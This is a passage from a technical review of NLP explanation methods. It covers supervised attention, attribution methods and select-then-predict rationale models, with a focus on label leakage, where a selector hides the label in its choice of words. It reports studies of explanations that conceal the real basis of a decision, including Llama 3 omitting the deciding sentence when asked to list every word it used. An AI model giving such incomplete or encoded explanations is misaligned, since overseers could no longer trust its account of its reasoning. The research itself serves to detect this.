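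The second network's loss has much the same form as the loss for supervised attention. In both, one term constrains the predictions, and the other shifts the attention for reasons unrelated to the predictions. If a network can move its attention this far and keep its predictions, it could also move its attention onto human highlights and still rely on the same words as before.

### Finding the most influential word

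Jain and Wallace had called tying attention to human rationales a promising remedy, and Zhong and colleagues tested it in the same year. Zhong and colleagues' network reads a sentence with a marked source and target and predicts the relation between them. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the source is "Socialized medicine", the target is "Medicare", and "hurt" expresses the relation.

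Zhong and colleagues used two collections. GFBF labels whether one thing helps or harms another, and its highlights average fewer than two words. MPQA labels attitudes as positive, neutral or negative, and its highlights average more than four words. In the harder version of each task, the network must also recognise pairs with no relation, for which the attention target gives every word the same weight. They compared supervised attention with a network that has an extra output for predicting the highlighted words but no supervision of its attention. The table gives F-scores for the harder versions and accuracies for the others, in per cent.

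| Task | Ordinary attention | Extra output for highlights | Supervised attention | Gain over ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA, with unrelated pairs | 32.7 | 34.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| MPQA, related pairs only | 62.4 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 6.3 |
| GFBF, with unrelated pairs | 60.4 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 5.0 |
| GFBF, related pairs only | 80.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 8.3 |

These gains are far larger than most in later work with BERT, perhaps because the training sets were small. GFBF had only about 700 related pairs for training in each round of cross-validation. On Zhong and colleagues' held-out data, the gains ranged from 2.8 to 9.2 points. About 100 highlights were enough for a gain of roughly 2.5 points.

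To test faithfulness, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and noted which replacement lowered the network's confidence most. Because the replacement happens in the text itself, the test also captures any influence that passes through other words' representations. It would catch "Acme" in the earlier example. Zhong and colleagues then measured how hard this most influential word is to find from the attention weights:

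- Probes-needed is the word's rank when all words are sorted by attention, so 1 is the best score.
- Mass-needed is the total attention on the words ranked above it, so 0 is the best score.

Suppose the weights for "Acme made a dull film" are 0.80 on "dull", 0.08 on "film", 0.05 on "made", 0.04 on "Acme" and 0.03 on "a". If "Acme" is the most influential word, probes-needed is 4 and mass-needed is 0.80 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.93. The paper's formula for mass-needed adds 1 to this sum, which would make every score at least 1. The reported scores go as low as 0.10, so they evidently leave out the 1.

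On GFBF, supervision brought the attention and the most influential word together. Each cell gives the average for correct predictions, then for wrong ones.

| Training on GFBF | Probes-needed | Mass-needed |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 8.46 / 8.71 | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| 100 highlights | 2.06 / 3.24 | 0.12 / 0.20 |
| All highlights | 2.02 / 2.68 | 0.10 / 0.16 |

This is the best result for supervised attention in any of these tests, but it has two possible explanations. Supervision may have made the network rely more on words like "hurt". Or the network may have relied on "hurt" all along, and supervision only moved the attention there. The network without highlights was right 80.4% of the time on related pairs, which would be difficult if it ignored the verb. In the second case, the attention shows more accurately what the network relies on, but supervision doesn't further constrain the prediction.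 Zhong and colleagues did not report whether the most influential word changed. The measures also consider only one word per sentence, so they would miss a studio name that had nearly as much influence.

### People preferred the less faithful display

Zhong and colleagues also asked people to compare the two kinds of attention on MPQA sentences that both networks had labelled correctly. In about 700 judgements, people preferred the supervised attention 34.7% of the time and the ordinary attention 18.0%, and judged the rest ties. They called the supervised attention a sensible explanation in 93.3% of cases and the ordinary attention in 87.9%.

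Yet finding the most influential word from the supervised attention took 16.98 probes and a mass of 0.688. Zhong and colleagues call this worse than chance because they assume that chance gives a mass of 0.5, which is true only if the attention is spread almost evenly. With the weights in the "Acme" example, the five words have mass-needed scores of 0, 0.80, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.97, so a word chosen at random would average 0.72. In a long sentence with nearly all the attention on one word, the average approaches 1. A random order would need 17 probes on average in a 33-word sentence. The supervised attention on MPQA may therefore have been no worse than chance, but there is little sign that it was much better. The same correction applies to the mass of 0.78 for ordinary attention on GFBF, which Zhong and colleagues take as evidence that the attention was systematically wrong.

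They suspect that MPQA's long highlights are to blame. In "dissatisfaction over", for instance, the network may not need "over", in which case the target gives weight to a useless word. They did not test this, and it is doubtful as a full explanation. If a highlight has five words, one of them decisive, and the attention matches the highlight, the decisive word ranks fifth at worst. The extra words could therefore add a few probes but could not raise the average to 17.

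For the average to be that high, the supervised attention must often have missed the highlight in new sentences, or the most influential word must often have been outside it. Long highlights could contribute to the first problem if varied phrases are harder to learn than single verbs. They could also distort the test, because replacing any one word in "has no greater desire than" may leave enough of the phrase for the network to recognise it, and a less important word elsewhere could then appear the most influential. Retraining on MPQA with every highlight cut to its main word, and testing by replacing whole phrases, would separate these possibilities.

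### Hate speech

The HateXplain dataset provides another test with fairly long highlights, about 5.5 words in posts that average 23. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network and BERT on this dataset, each with and without supervised attention. In BERT, they supervised the summary position's attention in the last layer. They displayed five words per post, chosen by either attention or LIME, and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Each cell gives the result without supervision first, then with it.

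| Network | Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

Comparing scores between two networks is risky, because one may react more strongly to sentences with missing words. Comparing attention with LIME inside the same network avoids much of this problem. In BERT without supervision, deleting the words chosen by attention lowered the probability slightly more than deleting those chosen by LIME. With supervision, deleting LIME's words lowered it clearly more, by 0.500 against 0.424. The recurrent network showed a smaller shift in the same direction. Relative to LIME, attention was therefore a worse guide to influential words after supervision than before.

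For BERT, supervision reduced the agreement between the displayed words and the human highlights, which it was meant to increase. Word F1 fell from 0.497 to 0.411, although it rose from 0.369 to 0.506 for the recurrent network. Mathew and colleagues had chosen the strength of supervision for its effect on classification. They report that stronger supervision improved sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) found the best values of both with weak supervision (a λ of 1 instead of 100), while agreement with the highlights was generally better with strong supervision.

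A later method, published by Eilertsen and colleagues in 2025, solved the problem of agreement with human rationales, with a word F1 of 0.651, but its comprehensiveness was still slightly below that of ordinary BERT attention, so the problem of faithfulness remained. On 7,000 Portuguese comments, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.454 for supervised attention. Earlier researchers had measured 0.909 for LIME's explanations of the same pretrained network, fine-tuned without attention supervision. Differences in training may account for some of that gap, but the gap suggests that the supervised head's attention weights miss much of what a deletion-based method can find.

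### Local and global attribution

Ferreira and colleagues tested more directly whether supervised attention changes what a network relies on. They supervised one attribution method during training, then examined the network with others they had not supervised. If the network has learned to rely on the highlighted words, the other methods should show this too.

Top-layer attention is a local method, limited to one layer, while a global method follows influence from the input words through all the layers. Attention rollout, for example, first averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, to allow for the residual connections, and then multiplies the results for all layers:

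R = (0.5A_L + 0.5I) × … × (0.5A₁ + 0.5I)

In the first layer of an example two-layer network, the position for "dull" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Acme" and 0.4 to itself, while the summary position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the summary position gives all its attention to "dull", so top-layer attention is 1 for "dull" and 0 for "Acme". Under rollout, the "dull" position after the first layer consists of 0.3 "Acme" and 0.7 "dull". The summary position takes half of that, so its rollout weights are 0.15 for "Acme", 0.35 for "dull" and 0.5 for itself. "Acme" therefore has 30% of the weight on words. A loss on top-layer attention is already at its minimum here, while a loss on rollout would reduce the first layer's attention to "Acme".

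Ferreira and colleagues used four other global methods. Input × gradient multiplies each input value by the output's gradient. ALTI measures how much each position's vector contributes to the next layer and combines these contributions across layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every vector into parts that belong to the separate input words and carries these parts through the whole network. The fourth method is a version of DecompX that also includes the final classifier.

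They trained BigBird, a transformer, on sentences from film reviews, with highlights that a simple procedure derived from the dataset's human annotations. Each condition had 15 training runs with different random starting points. They measured agreement with the highlights by AUC, here the percentage chance that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one. Random scores would give 50.

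| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Supervised attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Supervised rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |

Supervised attention raised agreement by 43 points for top-layer attention but changed it by at most half a point for three of the other methods. Agreement for ALTI rose by 5.5 points, but ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention weights, so some of that rise may be a direct effect of the supervision. In a layer-by-layer comparison, agreement improved only in the top layer.

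A network could switch from some words to others without changing its overall agreement with highlights, so Ferreira and colleagues also compared each method's word rankings before and after supervision, with the differences between ordinary training runs as a baseline. The rankings from every method except top-layer attention changed about as little as they do between two ordinary runs. This suggests that the network met the attention target almost entirely through changes in the one layer where the loss measured it.

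### Forcing a global method to match

Supervised rollout had hardly any effect, even on rollout itself. The usual combined loss lets a network keep its label loss low while its explanation loss, the mismatch with the highlights, stays high. Ferreira and colleagues ruled this out by turning the second loss into a condition:

minimise the label loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They trained networks on the explanation loss alone to find the lowest value it could reach, then set b close to that value. For rollout, the lowest explanation loss was 0.032. Training with the ordinary combined objective only reduced it to 0.064, while training with the constrained objective reduced it to 0.033. The table gives the resulting agreement with the highlights.

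| Constrained method | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

Most other attribution methods gave nearly the same results even when top-layer attention had to match the highlights almost as closely as it could. Constraining attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, changed the results of all of them. Both cases used the same highlights, so the difference came from how much of the network the supervision covered, not from the highlights' length or quality.

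The change had a drawback. The next table gives F1 on the training domain's development set and on four collections of longer reviews from other sources.

| Training | Film sentences | Movie Reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 92.95 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Supervised attention | 93.56 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
| Constrained attention | 93.41 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
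| Constrained rollout | 90.78 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Constrained input × gradient | 90.64 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

Constraining top-layer attention did not lower performance on the film sentences, as one would expect if the constraint barely affects how the network reaches its predictions. Constraining rollout lowered performance by about two points on the film sentences and by between 1.5 and 2.5 points on the other collections. The unhighlighted words had apparently been useful, and the network did worse when it had to rely on them less. Training with constrained input × gradient was unstable, and only about one run in three reduced both losses.

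Ordinary supervised attention has the highest averages on Movie Reviews and Yelp, but the improvements are small compared with the variation between runs. The gain of 2.1 points on Movie Reviews is about 1.6 standard errors, and only the gain on Yelp exceeds two standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues observe that supervision mostly reduced the number of runs that did badly on new sources. Greater reliance on highlighted words probably did not cause this, because the networks that relied on them more did worse. Across runs, agreement with the highlights also did not predict F1 on the other collections.

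### What agreement between methods can prove

Suppose top-layer attention gives all its weight to "dull", while several global methods rank "Acme" first. These cannot all be right about what the network relies on, and a developer has good reason to distrust the attention display. The results for supervised attention show this kind of disagreement, so they are strong evidence against the idea that supervising attention changes what the network relies on.

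The results for constrained rollout are harder to interpret, because methods can agree for reasons that have little to do with the network. ALTI combines layers in a similar way to rollout, so its rise from 59.0 to 87.9 is weaker evidence. DecompX does not multiply attention matrices, so its rise from 57.5 to 81.3 is stronger evidence, as is the smaller rise in input × gradient. Ferreira and colleagues also checked the methods by deleting words, and ALTI and DecompX performed best. But that check used the network trained on labels only, and a method that works well there may work less well on a network whose training rewarded a particular attribution pattern.

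Even if every method were accurate, AUC would reflect only the order of the words, not how much each contributes. Suppose one highlighted word contributes 1.0 to a score and nine unhighlighted words contribute 0.3 each. The highlighted word ranks first, so the AUC is 100, but the other words supply 2.7 of the 3.7 total, or 73%. A rollout AUC of 89.1 is therefore compatible with predictions that depend mostly on text outside the highlights.

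The constraint also had less effect on new text. On 50 Yelp reviews that Ferreira and colleagues annotated with help from a language model, constraining rollout raised agreement for DecompX from 60.3 to 67.9, compared with a rise of almost 24 points on the film sentences. On Movie Reviews, agreement for input × gradient rose only from 58.1 to 59.3. The match came from training on film sentences, and the architecture does not enforce it on other text.

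## Tests of what a selection mask fails to constrain

DeYoung et al. and Jain et al. call select-then-predict models faithful by construction, because the mask limits the predictor's input. But a selection carries information both in the selected words and in the selector's choice of them over the others. Label leakage occurs when the choice reveals more about the label than the words do.

### A label hidden in the choice of words

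Suppose a selector may keep one word per review, and every review contains both "the" and "film". Given "the film is wonderful", the selector can detect the praise because it reads the whole text. It picks "the" for positive reviews and "film" for negative ones, and the predictor learns that "the" means positive. If the selector classifies 95% of reviews correctly, the predictor will also be right 95% of the time. The exclusion guarantee holds, because the predictor never received "wonderful". Yet a person who sees "the" highlighted learns nothing about why the selector classified the review as positive.

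Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a formal definition by comparing two probabilities:

P(label | the text has these words in these positions)
P(label | the text has these words in these positions, and the selector chose them)

A selection is encoding if the two differ. If half the reviews are positive, the probabilities for "the" are 0.50 and 0.95.

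Joint training can reward such a code. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) consider inputs that fully determine the label and have at least as many features as there are labels. They prove that, with a penalty on the number of selected features, the best joint solution selects at most one feature per example. In an eight-word review, there are eight ways to select a single word, and a code for two labels needs only two of them. If the real evidence is "slow but rewarding", passing it on requires selecting three words, while the code requires only one and so incurs a smaller penalty. The proof describes the best possible solution, which training may not find.

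*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build a code that is harder to spot. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole review and labels it positive or negative. A selector then picks the three most positive words if the label is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative, and a predictor learns to recover the label from those words. A single network can learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, so the finished system looks like any other select-then-predict model. Its highlights would also look sensible, even though a hidden classifier had made the decision using every word.

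### Checking the words left out

If a selector passes on a code, the real evidence stays in the text it drops. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, used this to detect and discourage what they call degenerate selections. They added a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the dropped words alone. The selector incurs a penalty unless the complement predictor's loss exceeds the ordinary predictor's by a margin h:

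penalty = max(0, predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h)

If the selector selects "the" from "the film is wonderful", both predictors can have a loss near zero, so the penalty is about h. If it selects "wonderful", the complement predictor has only "the film is" and can do no better than chance. Its loss is then about 0.69, so the penalty is zero for any h up to about that value.

The experiments used reviews of beer appearance, with selections averaging eight words and no human highlights in training. In some runs the selector also received the label predicted by a full-text classifier, which made it very easy to encode that label in the choice of words. For models without a complement predictor, one was trained afterwards to measure how much information about the label remained in the unselected words. A classifier given the full text reached 87.1% accuracy.

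| Selector | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from words left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Standard joint training | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Standard, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Given the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Given the predicted label, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The selector that received the predicted label matched the full-text classifier with about eight words, but it left more usable evidence in the unselected text than random selection did. This strongly suggests that the selector's choice of words encoded the label and that its predictor relied on this code. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and moved much of the evidence into the selection.

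The standard model showed weaker signs of a code. On a version of the task with unbalanced labels, it tended to select colour words such as "yellow", and reached 76.4% accuracy compared with 82.3% for the full text. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. But the result would look much the same if reviewers preferred some colours of beer, and the colour words would then be weak but genuine evidence of the label.

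Zheng and colleagues object that a complement predictor can't rule out a code, because a selector can pass on the evidence and the code together. From "the film is wonderful", it could select "the" and "wonderful". The dropped words would then contain little evidence, so the penalty would be zero, but the predictor could still get the label from "the" alone. The user would see "wonderful" highlighted even though it had no effect on the prediction.

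### Scoring the words without the code

A predictor can learn a code only if it trains on the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues therefore score selections with a separate network, EVAL-X, which trains on randomly masked inputs. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, whatever the input contains, so the mask carries no information about the label.

Their most extreme result came from images of handwritten digits. A jointly trained method called L2X selected one pixel out of 784, and its predictor still identified the digit 96.0% of the time. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. That exact score is unreliable because EVAL-X usually sees about 392 pixels in training. But a single pixel is usually just dark or light, which isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, so nearly all of the 96.0% must have come from the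 pixel's position.

Their alternative, REAL-X, also trains the predictor on random masks, and the selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays, ranking them by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the three jointly trained methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

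REAL-X can still conceal why it selected something. Puli and colleagues explain this with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a 90% of the time. If c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. A selector limited to one coin can look at c, show whichever of the other two matters, and never reveal c. When it shows that a is heads, the label is heads with a probability of 0.9. Someone who knew only that a was heads would put it at 0.7, because half the time a is irrelevant:

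0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

EVAL-X still rewards a selector for hiding c. Its score is the average log-probability of the correct label, which is −0.44 for the selector that hides c and −0.61 for one that always shows a. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one input on a similar simulated task, its selections for at least 80% of the examples followed the same pattern as the selector that hides c.

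The studio name plays the same role in "Acme made a dull but gripping film" if it determines whether the predictor receives "dull" or "gripping". Puli and colleagues also found this kind of omission in text, using short artificial reviews. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either a neutral remark or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a language model, to label the sentiment towards the film and select every word it had used to decide. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Llama 3 read the whole text, so the exclusion guarantee did not apply, but the result shows that asking a model for a complete explanation does not ensure that it gives one.

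### Signs of leakage in text classifiers

Most of these demonstrations use images, artificial data or a selector that already has the predicted label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested ordinary text classifiers for leakage. They trained a recurrent network to guess a model's decision from its mask alone, without the words. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the joint model of Lei and colleagues, the differentiable version by Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH. A dash means training failed.

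| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that the predictors used the information. A mask can also reveal the decision through the length of the text, regardless of which words are selected, because it has one entry per word and length may differ between labels. In a second test, counts of words, capital letters and punctuation marks in the whole text predicted a news topic 41.4% of the time, so 25% is probably too low a baseline for that dataset.

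The results for FRESH also suggest that masks can reveal the label without a learned code. Its selector and predictor are trained separately, so they cannot develop a code together, yet its masks still predict the label better than chance. This could happen if, for example, people use more words to complain than to praise. But on the first four datasets, the masks of the jointly trained models revealed more about the label than those of FRESH, as one would expect if joint training adds some leakage.

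Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that selectors can create correlations that the data do not contain. In one of their examples, the selector keeps only a full stop from a positive beer review. Full stops are equally common in negative reviews, but if the selector passes them on mainly from positive ones, the predictor learns to treat them as a sign of a positive review.

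One experiment is less convincing than it first appears. A selector was trained to keep 10% of each beer review using only length and continuity penalties, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy during training, while a predictor trained on full texts classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly. But nothing in the selector's training would have led it to favour one label, and the fragment-trained predictor did poorly on validation reviews, so it had probably memorised its training fragments. The 58% figure may also be too low, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments.

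In their other, more direct test, they trained an attacker, a second selector, to find words in a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means positive, the attacker can make it mislabel a negative review by selecting a full stop. The attacks often succeeded against the standard joint model. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability when given the attacker's selection, and the success rate fell to around 50%.

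A successful attack doesn't always expose a code, because the attacker might select real evidence, such as praise for a beer's smell in a review that criticises its appearance. If most attacks had relied on such evidence, training against them should have made the predictor ignore it, and agreement with human highlights should have fallen. Instead, agreement rose in all 12 comparisons on beer and hotel reviews. On beer appearance, with 10% of the text selected, word F1 rose from 48.8% to 57.8% and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. Each comparison used a single random starting point, so the individual gains are uncertain.

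### What human highlights change

The jointly trained selectors in these experiments learned without human highlights. Training a selector only on highlights does not reward it for encoding the label in its choice of words. If it selects "the" where annotators did not, its loss rises, with no drop in label loss to offset the increase. But the highlights themselves can reveal the label, because annotators often know the label when they choose them.

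The clearest case is e-SNLI, whose highlighting rules depended on the label. For neutral pairs, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) let annotators highlight only the second sentence, to emphasise that the two sentences play different roles and to keep annotators from confusing them.

Suppose a predictor learns only whether each sentence contains a highlight, without seeing a single word:

| Where the highlights are | Possible labels |
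|---|---|
| Second sentence only | Neutral |
| First sentence only | Entailment |
| Both sentences | Entailment or contradiction |

If the three labels are equally common, this predictor gets every neutral pair right and at least half of the others, for an accuracy of at least two-thirds. A selector that learns to reproduce the highlights has to distinguish neutral pairs from the others to mark the first sentence correctly. It therefore does part of the classification, with access to every word. The mask restricts only the predictor, which may have little of the classification left to do.

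Leakage can occur without such rules. In "Acme made a dull but gripping film", annotators would probably highlight "dull" if the label is negative and "gripping" if it is positive. Suppose that 90% of such mixed reviews are negative for Acme films and 20% for films from another studio. Cross-entropy is lowest when the selector's probabilities match how often annotators highlight each word. The best selector therefore gives "dull" a probability of 0.9 and "gripping" 0.1 for Acme films, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the other studio's. With a cut-off at one half, the predictor receives "dull" for Acme films and "gripping" for the other studio's. The studio name therefore determines the predicted label, even though the selector was trained only to match human highlights, with no label loss.

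Highlights may even help to hide a bias. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but expresses disappointment that it is so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative because of the word "Iran", and would label it positive if the word were "Hawaii". Annotators would avoid giving a country's name as the reason for a negative label, so a selector that imitates their highlights picks "disappointed" instead, and the user sees what looks like an innocent mistake about that word.

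When the selector and predictor train together, the label loss still trains the selector, and highlights may only weakly discourage a code. The supervised model of Carton and colleagues averages the rationale loss over all words. Suppose the selector raises its probability for an unhighlighted "the" from 0.1 to 0.9 to signal that a review is positive. The cross-entropy for that word rises from 0.11 to 2.30. With λ = 1, this adds 0.27 to the total loss for an eight-word review but only 0.007 for a text of 336 words, the average length in MultiRC. If the signal lowers the label loss from 0.60 to 0.11, as knowing the studio name did in the earlier example, that drop of 0.49 outweighs the added rationale loss in both cases.

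Carton and colleagues also train the predictor on full texts before joint training begins, to stop the selector from keeping everything or nothing. This may make the selector less likely to encode the label in its mask, because the predictor has already learned to use real evidence, but the loss doesn't prevent it. Predicting labels from a supervised selector's masks, and then from the human highlights it was trained on, would help show how much leakage the selector copied from the highlights and how much it added.

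### Three claims about a selection

The predictor in a select-then-predict model still sees only the selected words, but defenders of these models often claim more. Liu and colleagues write that unselected input is guaranteed to make no contribution to the prediction. The unselected word "wonderful" does contribute, because it led the selector to pick "the".

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

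- **The predictor used only these words.** A binary mask on the input guarantees this, although the predictor may have ignored some of the words or used only their positions.
- **These words are enough for a person to judge the label.** The architecture doesn't guarantee this, but researchers can test it by showing people the selected words alone.
- **The selector chose these words for a sound reason.** Testing this requires changing words outside the selection to see whether the selection moves.

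When the selector uses "the" as a code, only the claim about the predictor is true. When it passes "disappointed" to the predictor because of "Iran", the word is also enough for a person to understand the label, but the reason for choosing it is still unsound. Training on human highlights mostly makes the selected words more useful to people, but doesn't ensure that they are selected for a good reason.

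Zheng and colleagues tested how selections respond to small changes in the text by replacing single words in short film reviews with synonyms, for instance "story" with "narrative". They kept only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selection still changed in 33.5% of cases for a model by Bastings and colleagues and in 22.6% for one trained with REINFORCE. In the Bastings model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. These changes make it hard to tell what a selection depends on, though they don't show that the models used a code.

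People could not work it out from examples either. Zheng and colleagues showed ten of a model's selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, then asked them to match selections to the original and altered versions of other sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give 40 on average.

Users are nevertheless likely to assume a reason for the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people may take it either as a summary made before the decision or as evidence for a decision already made. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither if its selector is trained on the task. The selector may first infer a label and then choose words that produce it, so the highlight may not be a neutral summary. Nor is it evidence for a decision the predictor has already made, because the predictor predicts a label only after receiving the highlight.

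One proposal reverses the order. The predictor labels the whole text, the selector then picks supporting words, and a final step checks that those words alone produce the same label. The selector can no longer influence the label, so encoding a label in its choice of words would be useless. But the predictor is no longer limited to the selected words, and the check may miss other words that influenced it. In "Acme made a dull film", "dull" would pass the check because it gives a negative label by itself, even if most of the model's confidence came from the studio name.

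## Comparisons of masked and unmasked predictors on the same data

An input mask guarantees that the predictor can't read unselected text, which supervised attention can't guarantee, but the mask may reduce accuracy. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) gives the usual view that masks are more robust and faithful but force a trade-off with accuracy because the predictor can't read the full context. To measure the loss in accuracy, researchers have to compare models that share their data and pretrained network but differ in whether the unselected text stays visible. The accuracy gaps that DeYoung and colleagues reported on ERASER don't isolate this difference, and Ferreira and colleagues lost two points by constraining attention rollout, not by masking the input.

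In most of the closer comparisons, the unmasked models mark the rationale in the input or predict it as an extra output instead of supervising attention weights. They are still close substitutes for supervised attention, because their predictors read every word and "Acme" can always affect the output. But their accuracy may differ. Zhong and colleagues gained more from supervised attention than from an extra output for highlights, and Kamp and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pruthi and colleagues with the same result.

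### Tagging words instead of hiding them

Carton and colleagues compared their supervised masked model with an unmasked version on MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The unmasked version uses what they call importance embeddings. Instead of replacing the dropped words with blanks, it gives the predictor every word with a tag:

input at position i = eᵢ + mᵢe_important + (1 − mᵢ)e_unimportant

Here eᵢ is the vector for word i, mᵢ is its mask entry, and the model learns the two tag vectors. The predictor may learn to ignore words tagged unimportant, but it can still use them. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that tags give only a "weak guarantee" that the prediction uses the important words.

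They combined masks and tags with three other changes. The first makes the selector keep or drop whole sentences. The second penalizes missing a highlighted word more than keeping an unhighlighted one. The third, selective supervision, ignores the highlights of any text the predictor misclassifies when given only the highlighted words. They tried the combinations at several strengths, which gave 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, where highlights are single words and sentence selection doesn't apply. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

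| Dataset | Plain BERT | Mask, no highlights | Ordinary supervised mask | Best masked model | Best tagged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

The best tagged model was the best model overall on each dataset. Its advantage over plain BERT is statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. On MultiRC, it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the best masked model and 67.0% for the ordinary supervised mask. Changes that can also be made to a masked model therefore account for 4.0 of the tagged model's 4.2-point lead over the ordinary mask on MultiRC, and for 0.7 of its 0.8-point lead on FEVER. Comparing the tagged model only with plain BERT and the ordinary mask would overstate how much hiding text lowers accuracy on MultiRC.

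The reported precision and recall, together with the average lengths of texts and highlights, imply that the best masked model kept roughly a third of each text on MultiRC and about 15% on FEVER. A developer on either dataset could therefore have had the exclusion guarantee while losing 0.1 or 0.2 points of accuracy.

On e-SNLI, by contrast, the best masked model had a recall of 100% and a precision of 20.2%. A selector that keeps every word would get these scores if annotators had highlighted about a fifth of the words. When Carton and colleagues gave this model only the human rationales, its accuracy was 72.5%, close to the 73.9% of a plain BERT that had never trained on fragments. Its mask apparently hid nothing, so its 89.9% is in effect the accuracy of a full-context model. The model with the ordinary supervised mask, which did hide words, scored 1.9 points below plain BERT.

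Carton and colleagues also used regression to estimate the average effect of each change on accuracy across all the models. The table gives the coefficients in percentage points, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags instead of a mask | +1.2* | +0.6* | −1.0* |
| Whole sentences | +1.5* | +0.1 | – |
| Extra weight on highlighted words | +1.7* | +0.7* | +0.5 |
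| Selective supervision | +0.4 | −0.6* | −3.2* |

On MultiRC, tags helped by 1.2 points on average but by only 0.2 between the best models. The average gain is probably larger because it includes models with poor selectors. A predictor that can read the whole text can recover from a bad selection, but this helps little when the selector is good. Tags lowered average accuracy on e-SNLI, perhaps partly because some of the masked models in that comparison kept nearly all of the text.

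### Omitted and superfluous words

Carton and colleagues got the idea for the extra weight from a test on MultiRC, where a BERT trained on full texts does better when it reads only the human rationales. They corrupted these rationales either by dropping highlighted words at random, which lowers recall, or by adding unhighlighted words, which lowers precision. The rationales remained more useful than the full text until about 40% of their words were gone. Adding the same number of unhighlighted words did much less harm.

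On FEVER and e-SNLI, smaller omissions brought accuracy below the full-text level. Even among texts that BERT labelled correctly from the intact rationale, this happened when about 10% of the highlighted words were missing on FEVER and 3% to 4% on e-SNLI. On these datasets, a mask has to keep nearly all of the evidence for its predictor to match one that reads the full text.

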